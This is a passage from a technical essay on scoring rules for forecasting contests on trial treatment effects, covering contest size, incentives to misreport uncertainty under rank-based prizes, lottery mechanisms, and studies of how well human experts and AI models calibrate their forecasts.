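The Gaussian log score suits contests like the one at Novartis, where forecasters give a mean and a standard deviation for use in planning a trial. In the earlier assurance example, a forecaster whose uncertainty about the treatment effect was 6 points reported 2 points instead. Once the trial's chance error is added, the reported σ is about half the honest one. A sponsor relying on it would underestimate the risk of failure by a factor of almost four. The misreport lowers the expected log score by 0.85 nats but raises the expected CRPS by only 8%. The log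 score also penalizes the same relative error equally in large and small trials, which is useful when a contest covers many outcomes.

The CRPS is a better choice when the harm from a wrong decision grows roughly in proportion to the error, as with hospital beds, or when one corrupted result could decide a short contest. It works best if the trials share a scale and have similar precision. If their precision varies widely, the scaled CRPS keeps much of the CRPS's tolerance for large misses and prevents the noisiest trials from dominating the score.

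Percentiles and the WIS are preferable when forecasters have lopsided beliefs. In the 80–20 example, a 10th percentile of −0.12, a median of 0.03 and a 90th percentile of 0.50 show a planner that the treatment probably does little but could do a lot. A mean of 0.10 with σ = 0.22 does not show this. The planner would still have to ask for the mean, because three percentiles do not determine it.

Coverage is most useful as a separate check after a proper score has ranked the forecasts, because forecasters have no reason to manipulate coverage if the contest doesn't reward it.

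## How many trials a ranking needs, and when gambling pays

A proper score puts the better forecaster ahead on average, but luck can decide a contest with few trials. Prizes for the top places can also make misreporting worthwhile, even when the score is strictly proper.

### The noise in a lead

Suppose two forecasters both predict the right mean. One reports the honest standard deviation s and the other reports σ = ks. Write u for the distance between the observed effect and the mean, in units of s, so that u is a standard normal variable. Subtracting one Gaussian log score from the other gives

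honest forecaster's lead = log k + ½u²(1/k² − 1).

If the rival halves the standard deviation, the lead is 1.5u² − 0.69. Since u² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, the lead averages 0.81 nats, with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.12. The rival scores higher on the 50% of trials where u² is below 0.46, meaning the result is within 0.68s of the mean.

Over n independent trials the expected lead grows to 0.81n, while its standard deviation grows only to 2.12√n. The expected lead reaches two standard errors when

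n = (2 × 2.12/0.807)² = 27.6,

so the contest needs 28 trials. If the rival instead doubles the standard deviation, the lead is 0.69 − 0.375u². It averages 0.32 nats with a standard deviation of only 0.53, and the rival wins when u² is above 1.85, on 17% of trials.

A rival forecast with the correct σ but a predicted effect that is off by δ standard deviations scores ½δ² − δu lower. Oelrich and Villani give a general form that covers all these cases. When the forecast and outcome are both normal, the log score is a constant minus a multiple of a noncentral chi-squared variable (the square of a normal variable whose mean need not be zero).

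| Rival's report | Average lead of the honest forecaster | Standard deviation of the lead | Rival ahead after 1 trial | After 10 | After 28 | Trials for a lead of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ halved | 0.81 | 2.12 | 50% | 9% | 0.7% | 28 |
| σ a fifth too small | 0.06 | 0.40 | 63% | 36% | 23% | 188 |
| σ doubled | 0.32 | 0.53 | 17% | 5% | 0.4% | 12 |
| Predicted effect off by ½s | 0.125 | 0.50 | 40% | 21% | 9% | 64 |

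Gross errors in σ can therefore be detected within a few dozen trials, but no realistic contest could reliably detect a σ that is a fifth too small. The number of trials needed to detect differences in knowledge falls in between. The ideal forecaster in the earlier simulation, who knew the hidden state, would need 17 trials to lead the climatological forecaster by two standard errors.

These figures assume that both forecasters predict the same trials and so share much of their luck. If they predicted different trials of equal difficulty, it would take 53 trials from each to tell the honest forecaster from the one who halves σ.

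In a real contest nobody knows the standard deviation of the lead, and a short record can badly understate it. Against the rival who halves σ, about 45% of the average lead comes from the 5% of trials with a result more than 2s from the mean. Ten trials have a 63% chance of including no such result. When that happens, the overconfident forecaster looks better than they are, and the calculated standard error is too small.

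The more forecasters compete, the more likely it is that one of them beats the best forecaster by luck. Suppose the best forecaster is honest and faces 20 rivals who report the same σ, but whose predicted effects are off by ½s in a random direction on each trial. After 28 trials, the best forecaster is ahead of any particular rival 91% of the time, but ahead of all 20 only about 18% of the time. Even after 64 trials, when the expected lead over each rival is two standard errors, the best forecaster wins only about 64% of contests. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, reports simulations of large tournaments on yes-or-no questions. Although the entrants included very accurate forecasters, the winner was not even likely to be one of the most accurate.

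### Several outcomes from one trial

A contest can collect many more results by asking about every outcome in each trial. Vivalt's 1,459 questions came from only 36 papers. Outcomes from one trial share participants and a treatment, so a forecaster who overrates the treatment will probably err in the same direction on several of them.

Summing the scores is still proper, because the expected total is the sum of the expected scores whether or not the outcomes are related. But if they are related, the sum is not the forecaster's joint log density. Suppose a forecaster's errors on two outcomes have a correlation of 0.8 and both results land two standard deviations low. The sum subtracts 2 nats for each miss. A joint normal forecast with the right correlation would score 2.3 nats higher in total, because the first miss makes the second more likely.

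Dependence also makes the total noisier. If each trial has q outcomes and the leads on them have correlation ρ, then

equivalent independent outcomes = total outcomes / [1 + (q − 1)ρ].

If the rival's σ is wrong, the lead depends on squared errors, and ρ is the square of the correlation between the errors. If the rival's predicted effect is too high on every outcome, ρ is the correlation itself. With ten trials of ten outcomes each and a correlation of 0.7, the 100 outcomes give about as much information as 18 independent ones for detecting overconfidence (a σ that is too small) and 14 for detecting optimism (a predicted effect that is too high). Neither is enough to establish the leads in the table for a halved σ or a predicted effect off by ½s. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proves that in the extreme case, when the outcomes are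 copies of one another, no contest is certain to find the best forecaster, however many outcomes it adds.

Organisers can give a trial with 100 outcomes the same weight as one with two by averaging scores within each trial, then across trials. Vivalt weights papers equally in this way, and the choice affects the ranking. For papers released from May 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a lower mean squared error than the company's newer Fable 5 when papers counted equally (0.0226 against 0.0235), but a higher one when questions counted equally (0.0180 against 0.0166).

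A drawback of equal weights is that a small trial with one noisy outcome counts as much as a large trial with forty outcomes. Organisers who prefer other weights should set them before the results arrive, because if a weight depends on the result, forecasters gain by shifting their forecasts towards the results that get the most weight.

Organisers can measure the uncertainty in a lead by resampling whole trials. A computer draws trials at random with replacement, keeping each trial's outcomes together, and recalculates both forecasters' averages from the same draw. The spread of the lead over thousands of draws then accounts for the dependence between outcomes in the same trial. Vivalt used 10,000 draws of papers to compare two settings of the same AI model. Resampling cannot make up for a short record, because if no trial in the record produced a large miss, no draw will contain one.

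Leaving out one trial at a time shows how much a result depends on any single trial. A few papers caused much of the squared error in Vivalt's data, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.018 to 0.022 depending on which paper was dropped. That range is wider than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.

### What a prize for first place rewards

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting maximizes a contestant's expected score, but it may not maximize their chance of finishing high enough to win a prize. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first forecaster thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By reporting more than 90% instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, which raises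 their own estimate of their chance of winning to 80%.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed this case with two forecasters who value both their score and doing better than the other. They studied the best reply to an honest rival and the equilibrium when both compete, and found that a competitive forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe. As a result, well-calibrated forecasters can look overconfident, and so can a planner who takes their reports at face value. A planner can undo the exaggeration and remain calibrated if they know how strongly the forecasters are competing, which is hard to find out.

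With a normal forecast, the best gamble depends on the score the forecaster expects to need. A required score corresponds to a required density, and the curve reaches that density only within some distance of its centre. The distance is greatest when it equals exactly one predicted standard deviation. A forecaster who needs x nats more than their honest expected score therefore maximises the chance of reaching it by reporting

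σ = s × e⁻ˣ.

| Score needed, relative to the honest expected score | Best σ divided by s | Chance with honest σ | Chance with best σ | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat higher | 0.37 | 0% | 29% | 2.19 |
| ½ nat higher | 0.61 | 0% | 46% | 0.36 |
| The same | 1 | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| ½ nat lower | 1.65 | 84% | 90% | 0.18 |
| 1 nat lower | 2.72 | 92% | 99% | 0.57 |

The calculation covers a single trial and treats the required score as known. In a contest, rivals' scores depend on the same result, so the required score does too. The calculation still explains why forecasters misreport σ in both directions, since those who are behind gain by narrowing it and those who are ahead gain by widening it.

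MacKay describes both temptations in the football tournaments run by York's mathematics department. Players just behind the leader near the end do better by submitting bolder probabilities than they believe. MacKay was leading with a few games to go and submitted much more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the second-place player had been copying throughout.

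Deliberate gaming also happens in larger contests. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest, which gave prizes to the top five. Witkowski and colleagues recount that Landgraf modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to pay every forecaster in proportion to their score. MacKay points out that a bonus for passing a threshold does not work, because the reward is then no longer proportional. Witkowski and colleagues explain that organisers seldom pay this way because many small payments cost more to administer than one prize and attract less attention than something like the $1 million that Netflix offered for better film recommendations. The log score is also difficult to use for payment because it has no lower limit. At $1,000 a nat, the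 forecaster with the swapped labels would have earned $30,000 less than the vaguer rival on one trial. Organisers who refuse to charge forecasters for bad results set a minimum payment, which rewards overconfidence.

Lichtendahl and Winkler propose strictly proper joint scoring rules, modelled on sharing a business, that are meant to make forecasters cooperate. These rules suit a company's own panel of experts better than a public contest.

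Another option is a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no events, no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some different reports must do equally well. Their mechanism, ELF, gives forecaster i among n forecasters a winning chance of

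1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − average score of the others),

where the score is proper and lies between 0 and 1. The chances add up to one. Since each forecaster's chance rises in proportion to their own score, honesty maximises it. For several independent events, a second version, I-ELF, holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. Ordering the forecasters by lotteries won also produces a full ranking, so organisers can award second and third prizes.

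ELF is poor at picking the best forecaster. With n entrants, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster facing 99 hopeless ones wins at most 2% of the time. I-ELF becomes more accurate with more events, but slowly. It also cannot use the Gaussian log score, which is unbounded. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest with an unbounded score can both make honesty strictly the best strategy and reliably favour the forecaster with the better expected score.

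Organisers could instead use the CRPS, calculated over a fixed range of plausible effects and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the range runs from −1 to 1 on the standardised scale, and an honest forecaster reports σ = 0.10 while a rival halves it to 0.05. The honest forecaster's chance in each lottery is 50.1%, so honesty is optimal but hardly worth any effort. I-ELF would need about half a million trials to pick the honest forecaster 95% of the time, while the total log score would need 14 if neither forecaster changed their reports. A range a quarter as wide would reduce I-ELF's requirement to about 32,000 trials.

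*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that asking a large number of questions, which many organisers rely on, does not guarantee honest forecasts. In its example, one forecaster knows whether each event has a 90% or a 10% chance, while the others know nothing and report 50%. The informed forecaster is more likely to win by reporting 70% and 30% than the true chances, however many events there are.

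Hedging gains little in that example, however. With 32 events and the squared-error score the paper uses, it raises the chance of winning from 99.92% with honest reports to more than 99.99%. It also makes the forecasts 20 percentage points off on every event. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants both stay roughly honest if each thinks they can win and is unsure enough about the other's reports and the outcomes. A very long contest can break that condition, because the weaker forecaster eventually has no chance of winning.

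The winner can also be picked at random, with higher total scores giving a better chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, study a rule called multiplicative weights, which picks each forecaster with a probability proportional to e^(η × total score). A small η makes the chance of winning almost linear in the score on any one event, so forecasters do best by reporting probabilities within 4η of the ones they believe. They also worked out how many events are enough to pick a near-best forecaster. The table applies their formulas to yes-or-no events and allows a 5% chance of failing to pick a near-best forecaster. A forecaster counts as near-best if their average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

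| Way of picking the winner | Events that suffice, 22 forecasters | Events that suffice, 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score, if everyone is honest | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Multiplicative weights | 136,000 | 166,000 |
| I-ELF | 78,000 | 444,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a typical contest would need fewer events. The number of events needed for multiplicative weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, so it is as efficient as the highest total score up to a constant factor, but that factor is over a hundred. Organisers of contests on randomised trials may have a few dozen results, and with that many, neither lottery would pick the winner much better than chance.

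### The top three at Novartis

The Novartis contest ranked teams by the average of a subgroup score and a forecast score, and paid the top three. The scoring discouraged gambling on a tiny subgroup, but not gambling on σ. Every team below third place won nothing, so a large miss cost those teams no money.

The third-place team's final score was 0.90. Suppose a team's subgroup score is normally distributed around the average, with a standard deviation of one unit, and its honest forecast has an even chance of beating the contest's median. If one unit of the forecast score again equals half a nat, the team has about a 4% chance of reaching 0.90 with an honest σ. Halving σ raises that chance to about 16% but lowers the team's expected final score by 0.8.

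No evidence shows that any team did this. A σ that was too small could have been a mistake or a reasonable gamble, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. More trials would have made the gamble less attractive. With a single trial, ELF could have removed the incentive, but the best of the 22 teams would then have had at most a 9% chance of first prize. A less drastic change would have been to use a bounded score and split the prize money for the forecast score among all the teams by the same formula. This would have rewarded honest forecasts without a random draw, and the best team would have received at most twice an equal share.

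### The Prediction Tournament

Similar contests also commonly award prizes by rank. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, which asks teams how likely published claims are to replicate, pays first, second and third place. The Prediction Tournament for social science trials will award several prizes in each of two divisions from its $500,000 pilot fund. The open division accepts any method, and the reproducible division requires a package that regenerates the forecasts from the training data. Entries in the reproducible division also compete in the open division. The Agency Fund has committed more than $1 million to later rounds.

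Teams have three months from the opening in December 2026 to build their models, and forecasts for the whole set are due in March 2027. The organisers plan to score results in rounds in May, August and November 2027 and announce the winners in January 2028, though they call all these dates indicative. They will drop any study that shares results before the March deadline, and people who could know a result early must disclose this when they register. As of late November 2026, the organisers had not published the scoring rule, but they had said it would account for both accuracy and calibration and be the same in both divisions.

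The leaderboard will refresh after each round with intermediate prizes. These prizes make the incentives harder to manage because each depends on fewer trials than the final ranking. If 20 independent trials reported in each round, a forecaster whose σ was a fifth too small would lead an honest one 28% of the time after the first round and 12% of the time after all three.

Teams may also submit new predictions for studies that have not yet reported. This lets them learn from the early results, which is useful to planners. But it also recreates the problem at York, where players who could see the standings had reasons to become bolder or more cautious. MacKay proposes collecting every forecast in advance. The organisers could do this for the main prizes by scoring only the March forecasts, and rank the updated ones separately.

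## How well people and AI models state their uncertainty about treatment effects

The Prediction Tournament's open division will grade people and AI models by the same rule. Researchers have already collected many forecasts of treatment effects from both, but have mostly measured error size or counted how many results fell inside stated intervals.

### Human forecasters

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, as the Novartis teams did, but the average forecast for a study was still a good predictor of the effect the study found.

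Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in a study's field did not help. Some people were consistently more accurate across studies. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore propose shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records.

Greater confidence was associated with lower accuracy, and the Social Science Prediction Platform calls high confidence a warning sign. Confidence in a forecast differs from a stated σ, but if confident people also submit narrower forecasts, the log score penalises them for both their larger errors and their smaller σ. For example, if a confident forecaster submits σ = 0.10 and typically misses by 0.15, while a cautious one submits σ = 0.15 and typically misses by 0.12, their average scores are 0.26 and 0.66. Slightly more than half of the gap comes from the confident forecaster's smaller σ, and the rest from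 the larger errors.

Forecasters on the Social Science Prediction Platform have had little reason to work on stating their uncertainty well. Its leaderboard ranks people by mean absolute error, which does not depend on their stated uncertainty. People are ranked once they have made at least ten numerical forecasts across five studies with results (Social Science Prediction Platform, 2025).

### A trial that surprised the experts

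One trial shows how far off expert forecasts can be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either internet access alone or internet access and large language models. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus.

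Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted that share for each group. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
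| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The last column is the difference between the two medians, which may not equal the median predicted effect. It still shows that a forecaster can be badly wrong about both groups but less wrong about the treatment effect. The virologists predicted success rates that were much too high for both groups, but these errors partly cancel in the difference.

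Only nine participants completed all three tasks, so the observed effect is imprecise. The formula for a risk difference gives a standard error of 3.8 points and a rough 95% interval from −9 to 6 points. Even the superforecasters' implied effect of 8 points lies outside that interval.

The forecasters gave quantiles as well as central predictions. Parry and colleagues ranked people over 12 questions using a score for quantile forecasts, and ten of the top 15 were superforecasters. They do not report how many of the stated ranges contained the results, so it is unclear whether the forecasts were overconfident as well as too high.

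At the median predicted success rates, chance error alone would have a standard deviation of 6.3 points. A forecaster who predicted an effect of 15 points and allowed only for chance error would have missed by 2.6 predicted standard deviations. The same prediction with a σ of 12.8 points, the smallest that would have put the result inside the 80% interval, would have had a log score 1.9 nats higher.

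Hong and colleagues had been even more optimistic when they planned the trial, assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% to choose the sample size. Given the low success rate they observed in the internet-only group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### AI forecasts from registered plans

In Vivalt's study, AI models predicted economics results from registered plans. The study started with 39 papers that first reported results in 2026 and met the initial requirements, 37 of which described some form of randomised study. One AI model wrote forecasting questions from the plans alone, and another reviewed them. Later steps matched the questions to reported results, without access to the forecasts, and discarded clear mismatches.

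This left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Each model was tested only on papers released after the knowledge cutoff stated by its developer, so the newest models got fewer questions. The models had no access to the internet or other tools. For each question they gave a mean and several quantiles, including the 10th and 90th percentiles, usually in the study's units. Vivalt converted the forecasts to standard deviations of the outcome.

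The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 questions from 21 papers released from May 2026 onward. The table compares it with an older model and two simple benchmarks on the same papers. The last column covers only the 538 questions with usable standard errors.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting chance error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
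| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Astra's squared error was 39% lower than that from using the other papers' average effect as the forecast, and 55% lower after the adjustment. This benchmark had an advantage because it used results from the same period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. If both forecasts had normal errors and each used one correct σ for every question, the 39% reduction would give Astra a log score about 0.25 nats per question better than the benchmark's.

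Vivalt also compared the models with meta-analyses of older development studies. When used to predict a left-out study, the meta-analyses had a mean squared error of 0.035, after rescaling to effects of similar size. The difference between this error and Astra's is large, but with so few papers it could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The models' 80% intervals were much better calibrated than earlier work on overconfidence might suggest. For five of the six models, the intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of results, none significantly different from 80%. GPT-5.1 was clearly overconfident, as its intervals contained only 65.3%. With at most 36 papers, though, the test could easily miss a moderate error in coverage.

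### Knowing which effects are hard to predict

Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations, but its mean absolute error was 0.098. If its errors had followed a single normal distribution with the same mean squared error, the median would have been about 0.10. Most of its forecasts were therefore close, and a few were far off.

A simple mixture, in which errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on half the questions and 0.20 on the other half, gives almost the same figures: a median absolute error of 0.060, a mean absolute error of 0.100 and a mean squared error of 0.021. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of question apart, and uses the right σ for each, scores 0.38 nats per question more than one who uses the best single σ, 0.146, for every question. That gain is larger than the one Astra's smaller squared error would bring over the benchmark.

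Vivalt's results suggest that the width of a model's forecast interval gives some indication of how large its error will be. When Vivalt sorted the questions into five groups by interval width, the groups with wider intervals generally had larger errors. Part of this pattern may arise because the models gave wider intervals for small or noisy studies, since the prompts asked for intervals that included sampling variability.

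### Selection, matching and leakage

These results apply to a selected set of studies. The first step produced 14,103 questions, but only about one in ten reached the main analysis. Most of the others had no unique numerical result to compare with the forecast. Vivalt also favoured studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast. Forecasts tended to have smaller errors for studies with longer plans, but this varied between models and sources.

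Matching plans to papers adds another source of error. A paper may report a slightly different outcome or sample from the one in its plan, so a forecast can look wrong because the question changed. Some plans also included pilot findings. Removing the three papers with such findings cut 611 of the 862 questions in Astra's test set, but the mean squared error rose only from 0.021 to 0.023.

The most serious concern is that a model may have seen the results. Vivalt excluded papers if there were signs that their results had already appeared in talks, abstracts or news reports, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. The models flagged none in the 39 papers but flagged some in papers Vivalt had excluded, so the check can catch at least some leaks. Every model still beat the benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the model had predicted best.

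Leakage could distort a log score more than these checks suggest, because it can reduce squared error only to zero, while the log score has no upper limit. With a leaked result, a model could submit the exact effect with σ = 0.01 and score 2.3 nats more than a forecast of the same effect with σ = 0.10.

Vivalt also cites a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, which used simulated responses from language models to predict treatment effects. It covered mainly survey experiments in psychology and political science, and also a set of very large studies. Simulated responses do not automatically provide a σ. Adding more simulated participants makes the simulated average more precise, but it does not remove errors in how the model simulates people's responses.

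### Turning percentiles into a standard deviation

Forecasts like those in Vivalt's study can be graded by the Gaussian log score after a simple conversion. On a normal curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations below and above the mean, so

σ = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) / 2.56.

For example, if a model predicts a mean of 0.08, with 10th and 90th percentiles of −0.02 and 0.20, then σ = 0.22/2.56 = 0.086. If the reported effect is 0.15, the standardised error is 0.81 and the score is 1.20. The divisor would be 3.29 instead of 2.56 for a 90% interval, and 1.35 for the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

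The conversion assumes that the forecast is roughly normal, so the mean and median should lie near the middle of the interval, as the mean does here. If the forecast is lopsided, the normal curve will put the wrong amount of probability on each side.

The check does not test the tails. In the earlier example, where one trial in twenty has much larger errors, a forecaster could correctly give the 10th and 90th percentiles the organisers asked for, but these would convert to a σ of 0.107 instead of 0.148. This would lower the score by 0.13 nats per trial.

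Organisers also need to know whether the percentiles describe the reported effect or the treatment effect itself, because they would need to add the standard error only for the treatment effect itself. Vivalt's prompts asked about the reported effect, so organisers would not need to add it.

### Why good coverage does not settle the log score

Coverage measures how often results fall within the interval, but not how far outside it the others fall. For a calibrated normal forecast, results outside the 80% interval are typically 1.8 predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean. These 20% of results account for 65% of the log-likelihood score's average penalty for distance from the predicted mean.

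The average score can fall even when coverage stays at exactly 80%. Suppose the results inside the interval keep their usual spread, but those outside are typically three predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean. The average then falls by 0.58 nats. If they are typically five away, it falls by 2.18 nats.

A forecaster can also have good coverage without being able to tell easy questions from hard ones. In the mixture that resembles Astra's errors, a forecaster who knows the right σ for each question has 80% coverage and an average score of 0.88. A second forecaster, who submits σ = 0.132 for every question, also has 80% coverage but averages only 0.50. Vivalt's finding on interval widths suggests that the models do better than the second forecaster, but does not show by how much.

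None of the published results described here is a Gaussian log score. Vivalt reports squared error and coverage, and Parry and colleagues used their quantile score only to find the most accurate forecasters. However, Vivalt's replication package includes the models' responses, so researchers could convert the percentiles to Gaussians and calculate the log score for every question. They could also check whether a few large misses account for most of the difference between models.

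### Less encouraging results from other tests

AI models did worse on medical trials in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026). Three language models read registered protocols and predicted 878 risk differences from 655 trials, with a 90% interval for each. The intervals of the largest model, Claude Sonnet 5, contained only about 70% of results, and those of the two smaller models contained 58–63%. If the errors were normally distributed, Sonnet's intervals were about 63% as wide as they should have been, which would lower its score by 0.30 nats per prediction, and the smaller models' scores would fall by 0.6 to 0.9 nats.

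The models may have left out sampling error, but that could explain only a small part of the shortfall in coverage. Koyun estimates a sampling variance of 0.0047, while Sonnet's mean squared error was roughly 0.021. Leaving out the sampling variance would have lowered coverage from 90% to about 85%.

Koyun also hid the treatments from the models. Sonnet's forecasts had 57% less squared error than always predicting the average effect, and 46% less when the treatment was hidden. Much of its accuracy therefore came from information about the disease, the outcome and the trial's design. A model could score well across many trials this way but be little help in choosing between two drugs for the same patients.

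Models were also overconfident in a broader test. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about future events, such as the size of a silver shortage. The models' intervals contained between 61.5% and 79.1% of the answers. They did worst on very large quantities, where most models' intervals contained fewer than 65% of the answers.

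GPT-5.1 took part in both this test and Vivalt's. Its 90% intervals contained 74.6% of answers to the general questions, and its 80% intervals contained 65.3% of treatment effects. If its errors were normally distributed, these intervals were 69% and 73% as wide as they should have been. The model was so about equally overconfident in both tests, which suggests that stating uncertainty about treatment effects is not unusually easy. The better coverage in Vivalt's study may be due more to the newer models, or to prompts that specified what the interval should include.

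### When growth stops

More capable models do not always give better distributions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gave 27 models the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics and asked them to forecast later infections. In each simulation, a public health measure eventually made infections fall. The more capable models had worse continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance. When growth was linear before the same kind of break, the correlation was +0.61.

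The more capable models recognised the accelerating growth and extended it further. In a strategy game and in historical measles data, the same problem appeared mainly in the 90th percentile, which was higher for more capable models, while the 10th percentile hardly changed. A yes-or-no score at a single threshold did not detect the problem because it did not depend on how far the upper percentiles exceeded the outcome.

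The error could carry over to trials that report effects in raw numbers, although Merrill and colleagues did not study treatment effects, and most effects measured in standard deviations do not grow like an epidemic. If a model correctly predicts that a programme will prevent 20% of infections but puts the control group at 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, it will predict 2,000 prevented cases instead of 200.

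Converting a skewed forecast to a normal curve can make it worse. Suppose a model predicts a 10th percentile of 0, a mean of 0.10 and a 90th percentile of 0.20. If the trial reports 0.05, the forecast scores 1.43. If the model raises only the 90th percentile, to 0.60, the normal curve's σ triples and the score falls to 0.51. The curve's 10th percentile also drops to −0.20, which implies a much larger chance of harm than the model predicted. If the model raises the mean to 0.30 as well, the score falls to −0.04.
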